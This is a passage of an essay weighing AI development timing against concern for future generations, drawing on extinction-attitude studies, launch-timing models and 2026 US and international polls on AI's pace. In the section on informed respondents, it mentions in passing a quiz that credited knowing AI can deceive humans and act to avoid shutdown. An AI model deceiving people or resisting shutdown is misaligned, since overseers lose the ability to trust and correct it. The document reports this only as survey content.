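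Climate policy is poor evidence of whether people care about future generations. Emissions can rise even if most people care about their descendants, because each person bears the full burden of cutting her own emissions and gets almost none of the benefit. Climate change and leaking nuclear waste also threaten people who are already alive, so policies against them don't show that people care much about the unborn. Barnett's evidence makes it hard to believe that people would give up most of what they have for posterity, but it doesn't rule out a smaller sacrifice.

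### Asking people how bad extinction would be

Barnett also cited a 2019 study by the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber. They adapted a question from Parfit and had participants compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most people rank them in that order, from best to worst. The participants then judged which difference was greater, that between no catastrophe and 80 percent dead or that between 80 percent and 100 percent dead. Those who chose the second difference found extinction "uniquely bad".

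Different groups of British adults answered different versions of the question.

| Version of the question | Share who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras | 44% |
| The catastrophe sterilizes people without killing them | 47% |
| It kills people, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% |
| It kills people, and humanity would otherwise reach a utopia | 77% |

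Barnett quoted the researchers' conclusion that people do not find extinction uniquely bad "when asked in the most straightforward and unqualified way". That accurately describes the first row, but the share who found extinction uniquely bad more than doubled when the researchers reminded people that survivors could rebuild and that extinction would leave no future. The researchers concluded that people who get no reminder focus on the immediate deaths. Results were similar overall in samples of Americans and of British students.

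The sterilization version is useful because nobody dies. The blog post *against person affecting views* (2009) rejects such views using a similar case, in which everyone alive becomes sterile and is unhappy about it, but life goes on. A defender of the preference version could answer that the unhappiness is a sign that living people lose something they care about. The survey result gives Habryka some support, although it measured whether people thought the last 20 percent mattered more than the first 80, not whether they would call universal infertility a catastrophe.

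A participant can care a great deal about the future and still not find extinction uniquely bad by that comparison. The first 80 percent of deaths amount to about 6.6 billion people and the last 20 percent to 1.6 billion. To find extinction uniquely bad, she has to think the loss of humanity's future is worse than the difference, about five billion deaths. If she thought it was as bad as four billion deaths, she would be counted as not finding extinction uniquely bad.

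Caviola later worked with Matthew Coleman and two others on six studies of about 2,500 people in the United States and China. Participants thought preventing human extinction should be a global priority and deserved far more resources. But the typical American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent, and people thought it would have to be around 30 percent before prevention became the highest priority. Arguments did little to change their minds. These results suggest that people care about preventing extinction but don't think it matters more than everything else.

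### Giving up a tenth of one's life expectancy

To see how much difference a moderate concern for the future would make, the commenter who rebuilt Bostrom's timing model assumed that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. The commenter found the launch date that gives living people the most expected years, then moved it later until their life expectancy had fallen by 10 percent.

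With a starting risk of 20 percent and yearly safety progress of 10 percent, the best date for living people alone is eight months away and gives them about 1,120 expected years. If they gave up a tenth of those years, leaving about 1,008, they could wait 10.9 years by the model's formula, which matches the 11 years the commenter reported. The longer wait lowers the probability of catastrophe from 18.6 percent to 6.4 percent. If the starting risk is 50 percent, giving up a tenth extends the wait from 9.4 to 19.6 years.

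Life expectancy changes very little near the best date, so a slightly longer delay reduces it only slightly. If people gave up 1 percent of their life expectancy, or 11 years, they could wait 3.4 years instead of eight months, which would lower the risk to 14 percent. Further delay takes away more expected life for a smaller reduction in risk. During the eleventh year of waiting, each person loses about 17 expected years and the risk falls by only 0.7 percentage points.

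The commenter described the 10 percent sacrifice as a mild step away from a person-affecting view. Whether it is mild depends on how one measures it. Suppose a person values humanity's survival, apart from her own, as much as *V* years of her own life. She should then choose the date that maximizes

E(*t*) + *V* × (1 − *p₀*e^(−*rt*))

where E(*t*) is her expected remaining years if the launch comes after *t* years, and the expression in parentheses is the chance that the launch goes well. The table gives the results for a 20 percent starting risk and 10 percent progress. It leaves out other dangers to humanity.

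| Value of humanity's survival, in years of her own life | Best wait | Risk at launch | Expected years she gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 months | 18.6% | None |
| 40 (an ordinary remaining life) | 11 months | 18.2% | One month |
| 1,400 (a life after a successful launch) | 7.1 years | 9.5% | 53 |
| 2,540 | 10.9 years | 6.4% | 112 |
| 14,000 | 27.6 years | 1.1% | 407 |

A person would choose the 11-year wait only if she valued humanity's survival nearly twice as much as living 1,400 years herself. If she valued it only as much as the forty years of life she expects now, the best date would move by less than three months, because she herself could gain centuries of life. But her concern for future generations may also grow, since they would have those long lives too. The utopia version of the survey suggests that people care more about humanity's survival when they expect a better future.

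The size of a fixed sacrifice also does not depend on what it achieves. If safety never improves, people who give up a tenth of their life expectancy wait more than four years for nothing, as the commenter acknowledged. Someone who valued humanity's survival would not wait in that case, because waiting would not make survival any more likely.

The jump from eight months to 11 years is also partly due to the high mortality rate Bostrom assumes, which makes his selfish date very early. With realistic death rates, the selfish wait is about ten years, and if people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy, the wait would lengthen to roughly 25 years.

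### A small weight on very many people

The 10 percent sacrifice stays the same size however many people might live in the future, but the total effect of giving each future person some moral weight grows with their number. If everyone in the future also lives for 1,400 years, and a planner counts each of them as some fraction of a person alive today, the planner chooses the 11-year wait once all future people together count for about 15 billion people alive today. The next table shows how small a weight per person is enough to reach that total.

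| Future people if humanity survives | Weight on each that gives an 11-year wait |
|---|---|
| 100 billion (nearly 800 years of births at today's rate) | 1 in 7 |
| 10 trillion | 1 in 670 |
| 10²³ | 1 in 7 trillion |
| 10⁵² | 1 in 7 × 10⁴¹ |

The third figure is Bostrom's earlier estimate for the Virgo Supercluster. The last comes from *It's Good To Create Happy People*, an essay that argues against person-affecting views and says the far future could hold at least that many people.

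Such tiny weights are a problem for anyone who accepts only the weaker form of the first premise of the argument for speed, that existing people's interests count most. If "count most" means that each living person matters more than each future person, the premise supports an early launch only if the future population is fairly small or the weight on it is minute. Otherwise, the premise supports an early launch only if it means that living people matter more than all future people put together.

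One way to defend that stronger claim is to treat duties to future generations as limited, just as a person might give a tenth of her income to charity without giving more whenever she hears of more people in need. Bostrom's moral parliament could also give the theories that favor future people a fixed share of influence, however large the future population is expected to be. Both approaches give future people's interests some weight without letting their numbers decide everything, but someone has to choose the limit, and the timing results depend heavily on that choice.

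Even giving future people enormous weight does not imply waiting forever. Binder's model, which counts only humanity's survival, gave a wait of 29 years from the same 20 percent risk. Depending on how much they value future generations, people would therefore choose dates between eight months and 29 years away using Bostrom's mortality figures, or between about ten and 29 years away using realistic ones.

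Barnett's practical argument for discounting the far future is that nobody can predict effects over billions of years. A limit is still needed, because although nobody knows what people will do in a million years, extinction would certainly prevent them from doing it. It is less certain whether a delay would make extinction less likely, and people who care only about the living need to know that too.

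## Do people alive today want AI to slow down?

When pollsters ask Americans whether AI is developing too fast or too slowly, at least eight people answer "too fast" for each one who answers "too slowly". These answers are awkward for anyone who wants faster AI for the sake of people alive today. The objection runs as follows:

1. The interests of existing people should decide how fast AI develops.
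2. Most existing people want AI to develop more slowly.
3. What people want is usually evidence of what is good for them.
4. So there is evidence that slower development would be better for existing people.

Supporters of acceleration who rely on existing people's interests already accept step 1, so they have to deny step 2 or explain why people's wishes are a poor guide in this case. The conclusion is only that there is some evidence, not proof. The argument that people have a right to decide is a separate one, about consent.

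### Polls on the pace of AI

Most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, according to four polls reported in 2026. The share was 63 percent in Pew Research Center's February survey of 5,119 adults (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). It was 71 percent in a May poll by YouGov for The Economist (*Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast*, 2026) and 65 percent in a YouGov poll three weeks later (YouGov, 2026). In late September, a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC found 64 percent (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

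| Poll of US adults, 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, May 9–11 | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| YouGov, May 29–June 1 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

The last column is the share left over after the other answers. It suggests that the two YouGov polls differ mainly because only the later one let people say they were unsure. Among people who chose one of the three paces, 74 percent said "too fast" in the later YouGov poll and 75 percent did in Pew's.

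The AP-NORC poll came just after researchers at leading AI companies publicly warned of human extinction, but about the same share of people said "too fast" as in February. Different pollsters ran the two polls, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of these people held their view for reasons other than the warnings.

Some polls make people choose between speed and caution, and they also find large majorities for caution, partly because of their wording. AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) reports that 77 percent of the 2,123 adults in a May 2025 Harris poll preferred that companies go slowly with AI and "get it right the first time". Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that the other 23 percent wanted companies to move quickly to speed up breakthroughs, even if that meant making mistakes. Few people will choose mistakes over getting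 something right. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Neither poll offered saving lives as a reason to hurry.

In 2023, the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation of AI, asked Americans whether to slow AI down or speed it up. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 72 percent wanted to slow it down and 8 percent to speed it up. In a more detailed version of the question, the share for speeding up rose to 15 percent, but the share for slowing down stayed at 72 percent. The extra detail seems to have swayed people who had no firm view.

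CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans in a September poll wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026), 49.5 percent disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its potential benefits. People may be much stricter about superintelligence. About two thirds of voters support a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause AI and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026).

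### Outside the United States

Americans are about 4 percent of the people alive today, and a presentist has no reason to give their wishes extra weight. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) report in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* that half of Americans said in June 2025 that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. That share was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed, including South Korea, where it was 16 percent.

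The polling company Ipsos has surveyed China, which Pew did not. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 cites an Ipsos survey in which 83 percent of people in China, 80 percent in Indonesia and 77 percent in Thailand thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States. Ipsos polls people online, so its samples in poorer countries are more urban, educated and wealthy than the population.

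Poverty alone doesn't explain the difference. People with hard lives have more to gain from abundance, but South Korea is a rich country and one of the least worried. Someone who likes AI products may still think companies are building more powerful systems too quickly. So the evidence for step 2 is strong for Americans and much weaker for humanity as a whole.

### Cures, longer life and extinction

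The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a fall 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults about "superhuman AI" rather than AI in general. Respondents read a description of superhuman AI as far exceeding the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. Thirty percent said nobody should ever develop it. Another 34 percent said developers should build it only after confirming that they could control it and make it safe. Just 16 percent were content for development to continue under current conditions.

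The Future of Life Institute is not a neutral sponsor, as it released the results alongside a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Its president, Max Tegmark, said in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted from 100 the 5 percent who supported the current path of fast, unregulated development. This would count as opponents people with mixed or no views, along with some of the 16 percent who would let development continue.

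The survey is still useful because it also included questions in which people judged possible benefits as reasons to develop advanced AI and possible dangers as reasons not to. Some of these questions were about "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled humans but not surpass them.

| Reason | Called it a good reason | Called it a bad reason |
|---|---|---|
| For expert-level AI: curing diseases | 83% | 8% |
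| For superhuman AI: ending disease, aging and death | 58% | 22% |
| Against superhuman AI: potential extinction of humanity | 66% | 23% |

People support using AI to find cures much more than using it to end aging and death. Part of the 25-point gap could reflect distrust of superhuman AI. But 60 percent called competing with other countries a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 59 percent said the same of superhuman AI, which suggests that distrust doesn't explain the gap. The gap was larger among people who knew the most about what AI can already do, with 91 percent supporting cures and 55 percent supporting an end to disease, aging and death.

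Americans had similar doubts about longer life when they weren't asked about AI. In the 2013 Pew poll, 38 percent said they would want treatments that slowed aging and let them live to at least 120, and 56 percent said they would not. But 68 percent thought most other people would want them.

Bostrom's 1,400-year lifespans require an end to aging, but someone who mainly wants cures may value a gain of ten or twenty years and little beyond that. In the launch-or-never comparison, the highest acceptable risk is 33 percent for a gain of twenty years, compared with 97 percent for a 1,400-year lifespan. However, many of the people Pew surveyed may have pictured extra decades of frailty.

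The Future of Life Institute didn't ask people to weigh longer life against extinction. At least 24 percent must have called both good reasons, since 58 percent said so of one and 66 percent of the other, but the survey can't show which reason they found stronger. It is also unclear what the 23 percent who called extinction a bad reason not to build superhuman AI meant. Some may have thought extinction too far-fetched to consider, and others may have misread the double negative.

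Häggström imagines asking an average person what probability of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He expects them to ask, with profanity, what the interviewer has been smoking, rather than answer 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent. He is guessing, and people might well give a number if the interviewer explained the choice. To ask fairly, the interviewer would describe two launch dates and give, for each, the number of people likely to die before it and the chance that the launch kills everyone.

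### Do older people want faster AI?

If people thought about the choice the way it is framed in the timing models, older people should favor faster AI development more than younger people, because they have less time to wait. Polls do not consistently show this.

| Poll | What younger adults said | What older adults said | Keener on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris, May 2025 | 74% of Gen Z and 63% of millennials want slower AI | 91% of baby boomers want slower AI | Younger |
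| Fox News, December 2025 | Under 30: more likely to want a slower pace | 65 and over: less likely to | Older |
| Pew, February 2026 | 61–65% say too fast at every age | 61–65% say too fast at every age | Neither |
| YouGov, May 9–11, 2026 | 64% of under-30s say too fast | 79% of those 65 and over say too fast | Younger |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Under 30: more concerned | 60 and over: less concerned | Older |

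In the Future of Life Institute survey, the people most open to superhuman AI were fairly young. Thirty-nine percent of those content with current development were under 35, while 45 percent of those who wanted it halted or proved safe first were 55 or over.

Party may explain some of the difference between age groups in the two polls that fit the prediction. Older Americans are more likely to be Republicans, and in the AP-NORC poll about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, compared with three quarters of Democrats. In its poll, Fox News presented speed as a way to stay ahead of China, which Republicans care about more than Democrats do.

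Older people expect more from AI in medicine than younger people do. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) shows that 63 percent of Americans aged 65 and over expect AI to have a positive effect on medical research and discoveries over the next ten years, compared with 43 percent of those under 30. Medical research was the only one of 13 areas where optimists outnumbered pessimists among all adults, by 57 percent to 16. So low expectations for AI in medicine can't explain why older people don't clearly favor faster AI development.

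Older people may expect better drugs for the next generation, not rejuvenation for themselves. They may also be thinking of their grandchildren, or have little idea of what is coming. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) finds that 21 percent of people 65 and over are unsure how AI will affect society, compared with 8 percent of people under 30. None of these polls included a question about a treatment for aging that would arrive sooner if AI moved faster, so they provide little evidence about whether an earlier launch would be good for older people. They do show that advocates of speed can't assume older people already agree with them.

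### How good a guide are people's answers?

A poll is evidence about people's interests only to the extent that its result depends on those interests. Suppose someone initially thinks faster and slower AI are equally likely to be better for people. She thinks there is a 90 percent chance that most people would say "too fast" if slower AI were better for them, and a 60 percent chance if faster AI were better. On learning that most people say "too fast", she should raise the probability that slower is better from 50 to 60 percent. If the two chances were instead 90 and 85 percent, she should raise it only to about 51 percent.

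The size of the majority is weaker evidence for its view than it seems. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if voters judge independently and each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, a large majority is almost certain to be right. But people who get their ideas about AI from the same news stories and films do not judge independently, so if those sources mislead them, thousands of people will make the same mistake. One truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed mentioned the *Terminator* films, although his biggest worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

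Bostrom lists reasons why the preferences people state may not match their narrow self-interest:

- They may have different beliefs about how risky AI is or how good life would be after a successful launch.
- They may hold other beliefs that his paper leaves out, such as religious ones.
- They may care about relatives or future generations.
- They may want AI sooner for glory, profit or influence.
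- They may misunderstand their own interests, or say what sounds respectable.

Only some of these are mistakes. A grandmother who wants a later launch for her grandchildren's sake understands her situation well. Her answer may tell us little about how to maximize her own years of life, but it is good evidence that she wouldn't want anyone to maximize them.

False beliefs are a more serious problem for step 3. They could make people too cautious if they have never heard that AI might defeat aging, or not cautious enough if they have never heard that it might kill them. In the Future of Life Institute survey, 79 percent of people with high scores on a quiz about current AI called extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of people with low scores. Informed people may be more cautious, but the quiz also partly selected people who had heard about the dangers,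 because it gave points for knowing that AI can already deceive humans and take steps to avoid being shut down. Among people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert, an unusually high 46 percent supported unrestricted development.

People also have reasons to want slower AI that are not in the timing models. In a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 71 percent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years. YouGov found that 74 percent of people who were very worried about AI replacing jobs their families depend on were pessimistic about its long-term effects, compared with 35 percent of those who were not worried at all. According to Gallup (2026), 27 percent of Americans have some or a lot of trust in businesses to use AI responsibly. Losing a job harms people alive today, so they are right to count it among their interests. A supporter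 of speed could fairly answer that unemployment benefits would deal with that harm better than a delay that leads to deaths, but only if those benefits existed.

People are less likely to have overlooked AI's potential medical benefits. Most Americans already expect AI to help medical research, and CBS News (2026) found in May that 71 percent thought AI companies were trying to encourage its use for scientific and medical advances, though 78 percent thought the companies were trying to give themselves more power. But the questions about AI's pace leave out the deaths that a delay might cause. People can believe that AI will help find cures without having considered that a one-year delay might lead to tens of millions of deaths.

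The polls also don't measure how much slower people want AI to go. Someone who thinks it is moving too fast might want an extra year of testing or an extra century. In the timing model with realistic death rates, people who face a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year should wait about ten years. Someone who accepts those figures and expects superintelligence in three years ought to tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast, even if she considers only people alive today. The polls are therefore a better argument against speeding up now than against Bostrom's models, since a pause is the best choice in many of them.

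The demand that superhuman AI be proved safe first is stricter. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, it takes 37 years to reach 1 percent. On Bostrom's mortality figures, waiting that long would leave people with about 570 expected years, fewer than the 700 they would get from launching immediately. With realistic death rates, roughly three in five people alive today would still be alive after 37 years. Waiting that long would then be better than launching now but worse than launching after about 17 years. Such a strict safety standard would be much better for the young and later generations than for the old.

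### Overruling people for their own good

Supporters of acceleration can accept the poll results and say that people would change their minds if they understood what they stood to gain. Häggström calls this reply paternalism. He concedes that it would be very difficult to learn people's true preferences and build them into a model like Bostrom's. If nobody knows what people would want after careful thought, opponents of acceleration can't be sure that the public would stay cautious, and supporters can't claim that it would agree with them.

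Paternalistic policies, such as seat-belt laws, usually protect people from risks they would like to take. Accelerating AI against people's wishes would instead expose them to a risk of death they have said they don't want, for a benefit many of them say they don't want either. Anyone who does this needs much better evidence that people are mistaken than a regulator needs to require seat belts. The obvious way to get that evidence is to explain the tradeoff to a representative group of people, let them question experts from both sides, and see whether they change their minds.

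### Does using AI show approval?

Another reply is that people's behavior shows what they really want. Pew Research Center found that 49 percent of American adults use chatbots and 24 percent use them every day. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72 percent have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50 percent in November 2024. Economists often trust choices more than survey answers because choices require people to give something up. If people rush to adopt each new model, they may want faster AI, whatever they tell pollsters.

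People who use AI more tend to view it more favorably. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from the summer of 2026, 29 percent of heavy users expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, and 29 percent expected a negative one. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 9 percent expected a positive effect and 54 percent a negative one. Using AI may make people like it more, or people who already like it may use it more.

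But heavy users do not seem to be demanding acceleration. Sixty-three percent of them thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 57 percent expected AI to harm employment. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Americans' views of AI worsened as their use of it rose. Young adults are the clearest case of high use alongside negative views. Two thirds of Americans under 30 use chatbots, the same share as people in their thirties and forties and a larger share than older people. Yet nearly half of those under 30 expect AI to be bad for society.

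People can use AI and also want its development to slow down without contradicting themselves. A student who avoids chatbots loses their help with her homework but does nothing noticeable to slow AI development. If her classmates all use them, she may feel that she has to as well. Similarly, a commuter may drive to work and vote for fewer cars in the city. People's own choices show what suits them given what everyone else is doing, while a vote or a survey answer shows what they would like everyone to do.

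The risks and benefits of current AI also differ from those of superintelligence. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash gets an answer within seconds and takes a small risk of bad advice. Launching superintelligence might give her centuries of life or kill her and everyone she knows. Her use of the chatbot is almost no evidence of whether she would accept that gamble, and even weaker evidence of whether she would prefer the launch this year or in ten years. Her subscription helps pay for the next model, so millions of users together speed up AI, but they may do so without wanting to.

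Choices in which people give something up for a chance at a much longer life would reveal more about what they want. Brain preservation is one such choice, and almost nobody has signed up for it, though this may be because most people doubt that it works. Still, if we judge what people want by their behavior, deciding whether to sign up for brain preservation is closer to the choice that superintelligence would pose than asking a chatbot for a recipe is.
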